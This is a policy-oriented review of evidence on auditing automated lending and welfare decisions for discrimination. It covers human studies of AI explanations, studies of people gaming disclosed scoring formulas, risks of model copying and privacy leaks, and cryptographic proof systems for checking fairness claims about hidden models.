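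Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, had 294 people act as hiring managers. Each participant chose between two candidates 20 times alone, 20 times with an AI's recommendation, and 20 times alone again. In the middle round, 14 of the pairs were a man and a woman, and the AI always recommended the same sex. Some participants also saw counterfactual explanations that referred only to qualifications, such as a claim that the AI would have preferred the other candidate if that candidate had more education. When the candidates were about equally qualified, participants followed the AI 70% of the time. Only 8 of the 294 reported noticing the gender bias, though more may have noticed without reporting it, since the question was open-ended and optional.

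The explanations were also false. In mixed pairs the AI's recommendation depended only on sex, so more education would not have changed it. An auditor with query access could have shown this by resubmitting the pair with the education changed. A tally of the recommendations would have exposed the bias even without queries. If the AI had been choosing between evenly matched candidates without regard to sex, the chance of all 14 recommendations favoring the same sex would be about 1 in 8,000. Every participant saw this evidence, but it was spread over 14 screens, each with a plausible reason for the recommendation.

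In the last round, people who had seen no explanations leaned towards the sex that the AI had favoured, while people who had seen explanations developed a new bias towards the other sex. An earlier experiment on bids for rental housing, which Goyal, Baumler and colleagues summarise, found that explanations made people's decisions less fair even after they stopped using the AI. The lasting effects of explanations are therefore unsettled.

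Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment that clearly distinguishes being suspicious of an AI's recommendations from correcting them. The 600 participants read 14 short biographies and decided whether each belonged to a professor or a teacher. The AI's recommendations mostly followed stereotypes, with men as professors and women as teachers. All participants received the same recommendations, but the explanations differed by group. One group saw highlighted words related to the job, such as "research", a second saw highlighted words related to gender, such as "husband", and a third saw no highlights.

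People who saw gendered words highlighted rated the AI's fairness at 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.5 among those who saw job-related words highlighted. They also overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often, but these overrides were no more accurate. Without highlights, participants mistook female professors for teachers 19 points more often than they did male professors. Highlighting gendered words reduced this gap to 10 points, because people doubted the AI more whenever it classified a woman as a teacher, whether or not she was one. Highlighting job-related words widened the gap. An auditor who looked only at the gap in errors would wrongly conclude that the gendered explanations helped people find the AI's mistakes.

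### Explanations that helped

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence in favour of explanations. In its studies, 818 non-experts looked at loan decisions through various displays, including those of SHAP and LIME. The better people understood a biased model, the more bias they saw in it and the less they trusted it. Stating the size of each input's effect, instead of leaving readers to infer it, made them better at detecting bias. The improvement was small, at 0.22 standard deviations. A randomly chosen reader of the clearer display would detect bias better than a randomly chosen reader of the other one about 56% of the time.

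Kaufman and colleagues also found that making the model fairer raised trust by 0.44 standard deviations, and that changing only the display so that people perceived less bias raised it by 0.19. A company could exploit this to gain trust without making its model fairer, so an authority has good reason to specify the display as well as the method behind it.

Small details in how an explanation is displayed can greatly affect how well people detect unfairness. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025), people judged from highlighted words how far a hate-speech detector relied on race, and the researchers compared these judgements with the model's measured unfairness. Some highlighting methods helped people considerably and others much less. One method worked better when it showed only how important each word was, and not whether the word pushed the result up or down. Goyal, Baumler and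 colleagues cite a study by Dodge and others in which showing people the outcomes of similar cases, which is close to what an auditor does with a pair test, helped them notice unequal treatment.

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 lay people to decide parole cases alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. They calculated how much each person's accuracy differed between Black and white candidates, regardless of which group they judged more accurately. The average difference fell from 27 points to 11, which Daish and colleagues credit to the chart.

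However, participants decided 8 cases alone, 16 with the recommendation and 32 with the chart. Someone who judges both groups equally well will still often get three of four cases right in one group and two of four in the other, which counts as a 25-point difference. With more cases, such accidents shrink. For a person who is right 60% of the time, roughly the average in this study, chance alone produces these differences:

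| | Alone (8 cases) | With AI (16 cases) | With AI and bias chart (32 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported difference in accuracy | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Difference expected from chance | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

Chance therefore explains the whole decline. Daish and colleagues had concluded from a simulation beforehand that the unequal numbers would not matter, but this calculation suggests that they did. The recommendations were also right only half the time by design, and a random number generator produced the charts, so neither gave participants any real information about the candidates. The experiment is poor evidence that bias charts make decisions fairer.

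### Professionals and inspectors

Most of these participants were lay people doing an unfamiliar task in a short session, and professionals might do better. The largest relevant experiment, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, involved about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from a fair or a biased AI. They followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), the fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not eliminate it. In interviews, participants put their company's interests before fairness. The study tested human oversight, not explanations, but it suggests that having a human review every case may not be a reliable safeguard.

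Experience may help people use explanations. In *Will Algorithms Blind People?*, Janssen, Hartog and colleagues (2022) tested the kind of decisions governments make and found that explainable AI, combined with experience, helped people detect wrong suggestions, though even experienced participants missed some.

In medicine, the results are mixed. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists were 79.9% accurate when they saw an AI's diagnosis and 82.7% accurate when they also saw an explanation. Of these, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% with an explanation as well, but the second increase could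 easily be due to chance. Both studies measured correct diagnoses, not fairness. A dermatologist can also compare an explanation with the mole in the picture, but a single loan file doesn't show how the lender treats a group.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes what people who oversee AI need in order to notice a problem: signs of it that they can observe in time, the ability to recognise them, and enough attention, motivation and training. An inspector has most of these advantages over a crowd worker, along with weeks to work, colleagues to consult, and legal powers to demand records. Above all, an inspector can count decisions across thousands of cases. But the laboratory tasks were easier in one respect, because the workers who judged loans saw only six inputs, one of them a strong proxy, while a bank's model may use hundreds. An authority therefore can't use the experiments to estimate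 how often its own staff would miss discrimination.

There appear to be no controlled experiments with bank examiners or professional auditors. A fairly simple one would give examiners the files of several lenders, some fair and some biased through a proxy, but include the explanations for only half of the examiners. Until someone runs such an experiment, it would be sensible for inspectors to compare approval rates between groups before they read a lender's explanations, so that a plausible story about debt or education doesn't influence what they look for.

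## Evidence that disclosure is exploited

Lenders and public agencies often refuse to disclose how a system works, saying that people would exploit the information. This objection covers four risks. Applicants might game the system, which means changing their data or behaviour to get a better decision without becoming more deserving of it. Rivals might copy the model. Explanations might leak personal data about the applicant or about people whose records the developer used to fit the model. Attackers might break into the computer system. The evidence is much better for some of these risks than for others, and each depends on different information, so an authority should ask which risk the lender or agency means.

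### Phone users who knew the formula

The most direct test of gaming took place in Nairobi, where Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, gave 1,557 smartphone owners an app that recorded how they used their phones. It imitated the apps that many Kenyans use to borrow money, which calculate a credit score from similar data. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making real loans, so they offered weekly payments of up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) to people whose phone use resembled that of, for example, a high earner.

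Some participants saw the exact formula used to calculate their payment, while others did not. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* gives an example formula that paid 5 shillings for every 10 calls made and deducted 1 shilling for every 10 texts sent. Participants who saw the formula could also use a calculator to see what different amounts of calling and texting would earn them.

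Disclosing a standard formula made it perform 23% worse, with a 95% margin of about 12 points either way. In the same study, disclosing a robust formula, designed to anticipate manipulation, made it perform 9.3% worse, give or take 8 points.

To build the robust formula, they first paid people to change one behaviour at a time and measured the response. Their model assumes that each extra action is harder than the last, which gives a simple rule:

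extra actions per week = reward per action / c

Here c measures how hard the behaviour is to change. Sending texts has a c of 0.035, so a reward of 1 cent per text produces about 29 extra texts. The same reward per call produces about 2 extra calls made (c = 0.48) or about 1 extra call received (c = 1.11). The robust formula for income therefore put much less weight on texts sent than the standard one did.

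The standard formula predicted poorly even when it was secret. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the formula's typical error was $4.00 when secret and $4.93 when disclosed, on payments that averaged about $3. A dozen measures of phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income. A bank that uses verified repayment records has better predictors that are also harder to fake. But each challenge lasted only a week, and real borrowers have longer to learn how to manipulate a formula.

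Authorities can also use this kind of experiment to test a company's claim about gaming without publishing anything. Once researchers know how easily people can change each input, they can predict how much disclosure would increase the system's error. In the 2020 version, they predicted that moving from a secret standard formula to a disclosed robust one would raise the error by at most 4% across all tasks, but they then measured an 8% increase. Although too low, the prediction was a far better basis for a decision than a company's unsupported claim. A survey can give a rough first estimate of how easily people can change each input. When the researchers asked 177 people, including academics and research staff, to guess how participants would respond to rewards, the guesses had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured difficulty of changing each behaviour.

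### Colombian officials and the score of 47

Disclosure did more harm in Colombia, where a poverty score determined who received welfare benefits. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) reports that when local officials received the formula, a suspicious jump appeared in the distribution of scores at the eligibility threshold.

Camacho and Conover's 2010 draft describes about 18 million urban records from 1994 to 2003. Each family had a score from 0 (poorest) to 100, and urban families scoring 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. Municipalities ran the interviews and processed the answers. Some time after July 1997, officials received the scoring formula in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, far more people scored just below 47 than just above it, and the gap grew over the following years. Household surveys in which nobody had anything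 to gain showed no such gap.

Camacho and Conover also looked for families in the same municipality and month with almost identical answers. They flagged about 415,000 people, 97% of whom scored below 47, compared with only half of the respondents in a representative survey. One municipality had recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. All of them had a score of 31 and the same supervisor and data entry clerk.

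Neighbours copying each other's answers could hardly produce this pattern. When the researchers recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most matched, so the manipulators had generally changed the answers rather than the scores. The jump at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were closer, which suggests that politicians were buying votes with health insurance. Björkegren and colleagues cite an estimate that the manipulation was worth 7% of the national health and social security budget.

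The release of the formula probably wasn't the only cause. Around the same time, people were learning that they needed a low score, not just an interview, so officials had more to gain from lowering scores. Before 1998, officials had tended to hold more interviews around elections, which required no knowledge of the formula. Still, knowing the formula made it much easier to choose answers that produced a score just under 47.

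### Visible questions and a secret formula

In Indonesia, people could see which questions mattered but not how much each one counted. For *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (2020), Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues worked with the government on its 2015 census of poor households, which covered 25 million households and determined who could receive benefits. They randomly assigned the country's 34 provinces to versions of the questionnaire that asked about either flat-screen televisions or the number of rooms and, separately, about either mobile phone SIM cards or toilets.

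Officials had explained in every village that the census would be used to allocate benefits, so households might have hidden their televisions or decided not to buy one. About six months later, in a separate national survey, households in provinces where the census had asked about televisions were 15% less likely to report owning a flat-screen television. A year after that, the difference had disappeared.

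Retailers' figures showed no fall in television sales, and Banerjee and colleagues estimate that at least 96% of the apparent decline came from what people told the interviewers. The number of active SIM cards didn't detectably change either, although that estimate was less precise.

This is good evidence that publishing a list of inputs does not greatly change how people live. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of publishing a formula, because the Indonesian government kept its formula secret and never used the new questions in it. Even if nobody gives up a television, false answers can lead a benefit office that relies on what people report to make bad decisions.

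### What makes an input easy to game

| | Kenya | Colombia | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| What became known | The exact formula | The exact formula | The questions |
| Who learned it | Phone users | Municipal officials | Households |
| Who could alter the data | The same phone users | The same officials | Households, by hiding or not buying things |
| Result | 23% worse performance with the standard formula | Many scores just below the threshold | Fewer televisions reported for a time, no fall in sales |

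Three features of an input largely explain these results. One is the effort needed to change it. Sending 29 texts is much easier than going without a television for years in the hope of a benefit.

It also matters whether somebody can check the answers a family gives. Colombian interviewers could see what a house was made of, and families had to show identity cards or birth certificates. These checks made it harder for a family to lie, but they did nothing to stop an official from altering the answers later.

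Who records the data matters at least as much as whether the formula is disclosed. The Colombian officials knew the formula, controlled the records and could gain votes from the result, so keeping the formula from applicants would not have prevented this fraud. Households can also game their own scores. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) found this in Georgia's national welfare programme, where many households scored just on the favourable side of a threshold.

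For the hypothetical lender, the risk therefore varies by input. An applicant can't easily alter missed payments that other banks have reported to a credit bureau. Income is harder to fake if the lender requires payslips or tax records than if it accepts a number typed into a form. If disclosing an input would ruin the model, the lender may have chosen a poor input, and verifying it or giving it less weight would be a better response than secrecy.

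Some people can also game a formula more easily than others. In the 2020 version of the Kenyan study, people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times easier to change their behaviour than people at the 10th percentile. A disclosed formula that relies on easily changed inputs may therefore favour people with time and technical skill. A secret formula may also favour people whose friends or paid advisers have worked it out.

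### Gaming and real improvement

Some of the changes people make in response to a formula are good for everyone. An exam gives students a reason to study, which improves their knowledge as well as their marks. If a lender tells an applicant that it would approve them if they had €3,000 less debt, the applicant might pay off that amount, which leaves them better able to repay a new loan. They might instead move the debt to a relative's name, which improves their score but not their finances.

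The difference is whether the change affects the outcome the lender cares about. Sending fewer texts to look like a high earner doesn't raise anyone's income. In practice the two are often hard to tell apart. Björkegren and colleagues mention a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which qualifying for larger loans was one of the top five reasons for saving in mobile money accounts. Building up savings for this reason may make someone a safer borrower, but not if they only borrowed the money for a week.

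When a company objects that people would change their behaviour, the authority should therefore ask whether the new behaviour would make the prediction wrong. A company that has evidence only of a correlation, such as between evening texts and income, can't answer this because it doesn't know whether the input affects the outcome.

### When secrecy costs the decision-maker

Secrecy can also make decisions worse. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has kept €500 in savings for six months, and 100 of its 200 applicants would repay. If the rule is secret, 60 good payers and 10 future defaulters happen to meet it. If the lender publishes the rule, all 100 good payers save the money, but only 20 of the future defaulters do.

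Publishing the rule brings in 40 more good loans and 10 more bad ones, so the lender gains only if a default costs less than four times the profit on a good loan. Meeting the rule works as a signal because good payers find it easier to do, but they can send that signal only if they know the rule. Sending texts is a poor signal because almost anyone can do it.

A secret decision rule may not stay secret. Björkegren and colleagues recount a news report of a fraudster who studied a digital lender's decisions for several months, took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. A company that assumed nobody would discover its rule may be badly prepared for such fraud.

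The usual remedy is to refit the model regularly to new data, but people can then adapt to the new version. In one of the researchers' simulations, the refitted model alternated between two bad rules, with squared errors of roughly 1,500 and 4,200, while a rule that anticipated manipulation had an error of about 7. The researchers chose settings in which manipulation mattered a great deal, so a gap this large is possible but may not be typical.

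### Copying the model

A rival that can query a model may be able to train a copy of it, and explanations can make this easier. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviewed 25 studies in which researchers used explanations to copy models or extract personal data. It found no type of explanation that was always unsafe.

Raw gradients can make a model especially easy to copy. A gradient lists how much a tiny change in each input would change the score. If a model only adds up weighted inputs, one gradient contains every weight. In an experiment on recognising handwritten digits, a copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients and after 1,000 without them.

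Counterfactual explanations also help people copy a model, because each one shows where a refusal turns into an approval. On US census data about incomes, a copy made with 1,000 queries agreed with the original model about 93% of the time. Researchers have recovered exact copies of decision trees and simple linear models under favourable conditions. Because counterfactuals show where the decision changes, an auditor can also learn from a single truthful one whether a linear model uses postcode.

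Weights from SHAP or LIME sometimes helped in copying a model. About 100 queries were enough to closely copy a simple model of breast cancer data, but the same approach failed on images.

An ordinary refusal letter gives a rival much less information than attackers received in most of these experiments. The hypothetical lender refused 1,050 people, so a rival would need nearly all their letters and application data to match the number of examples in the census experiment. An online service that gives anyone as many precise counterfactuals as they request is much easier to exploit. A company can reasonably limit such a service and still give explanations to its own applicants.

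### Personal data in explanations

Explanations can leak two kinds of personal data. They may reveal whether someone's record was used to train the model, which could be sensitive if, say, all the records came from people in debt counselling. They may also reveal the data of the person the decision is about.

The measured leaks about training records vary widely. An attack using counterfactuals for a model of US home-equity loans identified 5.13% of the people in the training data and wrongly flagged 1% of people who were not in it. In the same study, attacks performed close to random guessing in several settings with other datasets. In an experiment with recordings of brain activity, adding counterfactuals raised attack accuracy from 58% to 77%.

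For the person receiving an explanation, the main danger is that someone else obtains it. If exact SHAP values are used to explain a linear model's decision, an outsider who sees them can in theory reconstruct the applicant's data without error. Researchers have also partly reconstructed people's data from explanations produced by Google, Microsoft and IBM services. In another study, explanations revealed sensitive attributes such as race or sex more accurately than predictions did, and they still revealed some of this information when the model had never received the attribute. A lender should therefore protect a stored explanation as carefully as the application.

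Many of these figures overstate the harm from explanations alone. Oksuz and colleagues point out that the proper comparison is between the same attack with and without the explanation, but many studies changed other things too. In one influential study of images, a version of the attack without explanations also did much better than older methods.

### What the defences cost

| Defence | Measured effect | Cost or limit |
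|---|---|---|
| Clipping, masking or adding noise to explanations | 46.5% to 95% less leakage about training records | Average loss of usefulness of at most 3.3% |
| Slightly altering explanations to prevent copying | The copy's accuracy changed by 0.65 points at most | Hardly any protection |
| Fitting the model with differential privacy | A mathematical limit on leakage about training records | Can substantially worsen decisions and explanations |
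| Counterfactuals with differential privacy | Copying became little easier than without counterfactuals | The explanations lost some of their usefulness |
| Limits on queries | Slower copying | Copying with few queries can look like normal use |

Oksuz and colleagues emphasise that a defence is useful only against the particular leak it was designed for. Differential privacy, for example, adds controlled randomness so that any one person's record has little effect on the result. It protects the people in the training data if the developer uses it to fit the model, but it doesn't prevent someone from copying that model or protect a new applicant's data.

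Adding noise also makes explanations less faithful. If debt lowered an applicant's score by 0.15 and income lowered it by 0.14, even a little noise could reverse their order and change the main reason in the letter. Because EU law requires faithful explanations, a lender that alters them should have to show that the stated reasons remain correct. An authority should receive the unaltered explanations, or it may mistake the noise for a fault in the explanation tool.

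### Attacks on the computer system

Source code can help an attacker find programming errors, as the Spanish government argued in the BOSCO case. But most information about fairness gives an attacker no way into a server. Approval rates by group, the list of inputs and even the weights of a points score don't reveal passwords or how the databases are connected.

An agency can often separate the code that makes the decision from the code that handles logins and database connections, publish the former, and let security specialists examine the rest in private. It should also fix known flaws before publication. The 2020 version of the Kenyan study cites guidance from the US standards agency NIST on the danger of relying on "security through obscurity". If an attacker could enter a benefit database by reading the decision rules, the database would need better protection whether or not the agency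 published the rules.

### Fraud detection

Agencies most often defend secrecy for fraud-detection systems, where the argument that people will game a system once they know how it works is strongest. People who commit fraud are already willing to lie, and claimants supply many of the system's inputs themselves. If a benefit office announces that it investigates every claim above €1,000, it will probably receive many claims for €990.

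This justifies withholding exact thresholds and weights for inputs that people can easily falsify, but not withholding everything. A fraudster can't readily change their age or nationality, so disclosing whether a model uses them carries little risk. These inputs are also the most likely to raise questions about discrimination. Disclosing results by group is safer still, because a fraudster can learn almost nothing about how to avoid detection from tables like those the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used.

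Random checks can reduce the dependence on secrecy. Suppose 2% of all claims are fraudulent and a benefit office investigates 1,000 claims a year, choosing 500 with its model and 500 at random. The random sample will contain about 10 fraudulent claims. If the model's selections contain 100, the model is clearly useful. If fraudsters later learn to avoid being selected by the model, its total will fall while the random sample still contains about 10, so the office can measure the gaming.

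Nobody can evade a random check by studying the formula. Random checks also find fraud that the model missed, which lets an auditor compare error rates between groups. The drawback is that investigators spend time on claims that are less likely to be fraudulent and investigate more claimants who are honest.

### Who should see what

Disclosure doesn't have to be all or nothing. Oksuz and colleagues cite a 2025 review that recommends giving people different explanations depending on their role. For a system like the lender's, a reasonable division would be:

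| Information | Public | Person affected | Authority, in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, types of input and data sources | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approval and error rates by group | Yes, unless groups are so small that individuals are identifiable | Yes | Yes, with the underlying records |
| The person's own data and the reasons for the decision | No | Yes | Yes |
| What change would have reversed the decision | General examples | Yes, for their own case | Yes, with the method for choosing it |
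| Exact weights and thresholds | If the law already sets them or gaming is difficult | Where needed to understand the decision | Yes |
| Source code, training records and security details | Decision code of public programs, where safe | No | Yes, where the law allows |

Explanations given to individuals can become public if enough people share them. Applicants may compare their letters on a forum and work out a threshold that the lender never published. A company should estimate how much a large collection of these explanations would reveal before relying on them to keep its formula secret.

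The risk of gaming is a weak argument against disclosing a system to an authority. Inspectors don't normally apply for the loans or benefits they examine, and they don't enter applicants' data. Colombian officials could exploit the formula because they also controlled the records and gained from the result. An authority can prevent a similar conflict of interest by barring anyone who handles applications from the audit. It also already has a legal duty to protect trade secrets.

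Access to a system's data and formula can even expose gaming. Camacho and Conover discovered the manipulation because they had the complete answers and the formula, so they could recalculate millions of scores and look for repeated answers. Without the formula, they could still have seen the jump at 47, but they could not have shown that most of the false scores came from altered answers.

An inspector could still leak the model, or somebody could steal it from the authority. These risks are a good reason to run tests on the company's premises, record who opens each file and copy as little as possible. For some questions, a cryptographic proof may let the authority check a result without seeing the model.

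## Cryptographic and hardware proofs about a hidden model

Suppose the lender will not show anyone its model. An authority still wants to know whether the model keeps the approval gap below 10 points, and whether the same model decides real applications. In principle, the lender can use cryptography to prove both. It seals the model at the start, so that it can't substitute another one later, and then proves statements about the sealed model without revealing it.

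Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argued in *Accountable Algorithms* that technical tools can do more for fairness than insisting on transparency. Their blog summary, *accountable algorithms* (2016), recommends thinking in terms of invariants, which are facts about a system that hold for every input, such as "the same rule decides every application". Overseers should first work out which facts they need, and designers should then make those facts checkable, even if the rest stays secret.

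### Sealing the model

A lender can commit to a model without revealing it by publishing a fingerprint of the file that contains it. The lender computes the fingerprint with a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing a single weight from 3 to 4 gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. The lender therefore can't later pass off a different model as the one it committed to.

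The fingerprint must also not reveal the model. A points score with five weights between 0 and 99 has only 10 billion possible versions, so a rival could compute every fingerprint on an ordinary computer and look for a match. To prevent this, the lender adds a long secret random number to the file before hashing it.

### Proving a statement without opening the envelope

The lender could show that the sealed model refused a certain applicant by writing out the calculation, including every multiplication and the final comparison with 0.60. An auditor could check each line but would also see the weights. A zero-knowledge proof lets the auditor verify that the calculation was done correctly without seeing them.

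In the most common type, the lender encodes the calculation as a polynomial, a formula like 2x³ + 5x − 1 but far longer. The encoding makes a certain equation hold at every point only if every line of the calculation is correct. The lender commits to the polynomial, and the auditor tests the equation at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so if the degree is a million and the auditor chooses among 10¹⁹ points, the chance that a false calculation passes is at most 1 in 10 trillion. Random masking prevents the values the auditor sees from revealing anything about the weights.

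Proving a calculation often takes thousands of times longer than doing it, because every step has to be expressed in the proof system's encoding, where even division or rounding needs a workaround. Checking the proof takes much less computation.

### From the first commitment to the yearly audit

Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, describe a procedure that covers a model's whole working life. The lender would follow it like this:

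1. It commits to its model and to a set of test cases, and proves to the authority that the approval gap on those cases is within a public limit.
2. Each applicant signs their application, and the lender returns a signed decision. The applicant's device then sends the authority a fingerprint of the application and decision together, as a receipt. The authority can't read anything from it.
3. At the end of the year, the lender commits to all 2,000 applications and decisions and proves that the gap across them is within the limit. The authority draws a random sample from each group. For every case in the sample, the lender proves that the committed model gives this decision and that the record matches the receipt.

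The third step is necessary because the lender chose the test cases in the first step. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a valid proof on cases the provider knew beforehand may not hold for new ones, and recommends fresh test data that are independent of both the model and its training data. Real applicants provide such data.

To shift the reported gap by an amount ε, the lender has to falsify at least a share ε/2 of the records in one of the groups. If the authority checks ν records per group, its chance of missing all the false ones is at most

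(1 − ε/2)^ν

To hide 5 points of a gap, a lender must therefore falsify at least 2.5% of one group's records, and 182 checks per group give the authority a 99% chance of catching the falsification. Ordinary sampling needed about 1,560 cases per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap. OATH needs fewer checks because it measures the gap over all the records and uses the sample only to check that the records are genuine.

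Franzese and colleagues tested the procedure on a laptop with a logistic regression. Answering an applicant took about 0.23 seconds. An audit with 7,600 checks took about 83 minutes, most of it spent matching records to receipts. With that many checks, a lender has at most a 5-in-a-billion chance of hiding 1 point of its gap and at most a 0.9% chance of hiding a quarter of a point. The receipts also prevent the lender from replacing its model after the audit, which in the worst case could have widened the gap from 5 points to 80.

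The figures for large neural networks are estimates. For a network with 42.5 million parameters and a million applicants, the procedure would take about 115 days of computing. Proving every decision separately would take 17 years.

OATH assumes that applicants tell the truth, that nobody colludes, and that nobody invents applicants. The last assumption matters in practice. If the lender added 100 fictitious people to group B and approved them all, group B's approval rate would rise from 450 out of 1,000 to 550 out of 1,100, or 50%. This would match group A's rate, and every proof would still be valid. The authority would have to check identities against another register. It would also need the receipts to be sent automatically, since few applicants would bother to send them.

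OATH meets the limit by giving each group a separate threshold, for example 0.60 for men and 0.57 for women, which discrimination law may forbid a lender to do. The counting and checking would work just as well with a single threshold.

### Certificates for individuals and proofs of training

An earlier system, *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), gives each applicant a certificate. It states a distance within which the applicant's other details can change without reversing the decision, whatever the applicant's sex or other protected characteristics. A proof took 1.17 minutes per applicant on German credit data, for networks with two tiny hidden layers. Franzese and colleagues put the time at about four minutes for a network of 130 parameters.

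FairProof is mainly of historical interest, partly because of its size limit and partly because its certificates can be misleading. If a model doesn't use sex, the certified distance mostly reflects how close the applicant is to the approval threshold, so borderline applicants get poor certificates. Applicants far from the threshold can all get excellent certificates even if the model discriminates through postcode.

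*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZKAudit, a system in which the provider commits to its training data and weights and proves that training the model on those data produced those weights. The provider can then answer any question that the auditor can express as a calculation, such as what share of the training records comes from group B.

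Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that a demographic audit costs $108 in cloud computing. The figure comes from 1,020 photographs of flowers, so auditing a real bank's loan records would cost a different amount. A counterfactual audit, which retrains the model with altered inputs to see what changes, cost $8,456 for a small film recommender. They compare this with the $13 million that a large listed US company pays on average for its financial audit.

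ZKAudit hides the model's weights but reveals its architecture, meaning the number, size and type of its layers. It also doesn't protect against bad training data. If past loan officers wrongly recorded group B's late payments as defaults, the lender can still produce a valid proof that it trained its model on those records.

Other researchers have adapted proofs of training to models that lenders are more likely to use. *ZKBoost* (2026) covers XGBoost, a popular method that combines many small decision trees. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes Confidential-PROFITT, which proves that the developer fitted a decision tree under a fairness constraint. Franzese and colleagues object that a provider could train on data that makes such a constraint easy to satisfy, then treat real applicants unequally.

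### A fast proof of a weak statement

*FAIRZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) calculates a fairness score directly from the model's hidden weights and aggregate statistics about the two groups, without running the model on any cases. The statistics could come from a census. For a network with 47 million parameters, a single laptop core produced the proof in 343 seconds. The proof was 1,175 megabytes and took 16 seconds to check. As with ZKAudit, the auditor learns the model's architecture.

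The score is supposed to be an upper limit on the gap between the groups. For a logistic regression it is

0.25 × |sum of (weight × difference between group averages)| + 0.5 × sum of (size of weight × largest distance of anyone from their group's average)

A lender might use the model 3 × income − 4 × debt, in standardised units. Suppose group A's average income is 0.1 higher and its average debt 0.1 lower, and nobody is more than 3 units from their group's average. The first part of the score is 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175, and the second is 0.5 × (9 + 12) = 10.5. The total of about 10.7 is useless as a limit on the difference between two approval rates, which can't exceed 1. Almost all of it comes from the second part, which would be just as large if the two groups had identical averages.

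The published results have the same problem. All the scores in the experiments exceed 1, and some exceed 1,000. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing a model's score with reference scores for models of the same design. But two of their income-prediction networks had almost the same score, 57 and 55, although their real gaps were 9.5 and 0.7 points.

A lender could also manipulate the score by dividing both weights by 100 and moving its threshold to match. It would approve the same people, but its score would fall from 10.7 to 0.107. An authority should therefore not accept this score as evidence of fair outcomes. Comparing FairZK's 343 seconds with OATH's 115 days is also misleading, because OATH's figure includes answering a million applications and FairZK's includes none.

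### Proving that an explanation is correct

A LIME explanation depends on random numbers and on settings such as how much the altered copies of an applicant's data differ from the original. A lender could try many combinations and keep the explanation it liked best, and an auditor without the random seeds would struggle to notice.

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) prevents this. The lender commits to its model, and the settings are either public or part of the commitment. The random numbers come from a secret value the lender has committed to and another value the applicant sends, so neither side can control them. The lender then proves that it ran the copies through the committed model and fitted the explanation correctly. For standard LIME and neural networks with two layers of 16 units, proofs took up to 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check. A variant that first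 searches for a nearby case with the opposite decision took nearly 5 minutes.

ExpProof guarantees that an explanation was calculated correctly, but the explanation may still not be faithful to the model. In FinRegLab's tests on 3,000 refusals, the tools based on LIME were among the weaker ones for complex models, and proving the calculation correct doesn't improve a poor explanation. Yadav and colleagues also warn that a provider can train a model to produce innocuous explanations for biased decisions. ExpProof's main value is that it prevents the lender from using one model for decisions and another for explanations.

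### A test on mortgage records

*ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, August 2026) describes the system closest to a supervisor's work, designed around US guidance on how banks should manage model risk. The system proved the demographic parity gap on 32,768 real mortgage applications from 2022, split into 32 batches because a single large calculation failed. Each batch took less than 4 seconds. The result was within 0.3 points of the true gap in the full test data, about what sampling error would produce. The system also proved how well the predicted probabilities matched the outcomes, which took about 15 seconds per batch.

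During Uddin and colleagues' work, a placeholder code in the data was treated as a real, extreme number, which distorted the measured gap. They fixed this with published rules for cleaning the data. A supervisor would need to require such rules in advance, because otherwise a lender could change its gap by choosing afterwards which records count as errors.

The prototype covers one type of model, and the software couldn't handle gradient-boosted trees, the family that includes XGBoost. Uddin and colleagues built the two statistical proofs and the data-cleaning rules, out of nine kinds of check in the design. No regulator appears to use this system or any of the others yet.

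| System | What the provider proves | Largest model tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | How far one applicant's details can change without reversing the decision, whatever their sex | About 130 parameters | 1 to 4 minutes per applicant |
| ZKAudit | That the model came from the committed data, and the answer to any agreed calculation | Image classifiers and a small recommender | $108 for a demographic audit, $8,456 for a counterfactual one |
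| OATH | The gap across real applications, and that the committed model decided nearly all of them | 130 parameters (42.5 million by estimate) | 0.23 seconds per applicant and 83 minutes per audit |
| FairZK | A score based on weights and group statistics | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds |
| ExpProof | That the lender calculated a LIME explanation correctly | Two layers of 16 units | Up to 1.5 minutes per explanation with standard LIME |
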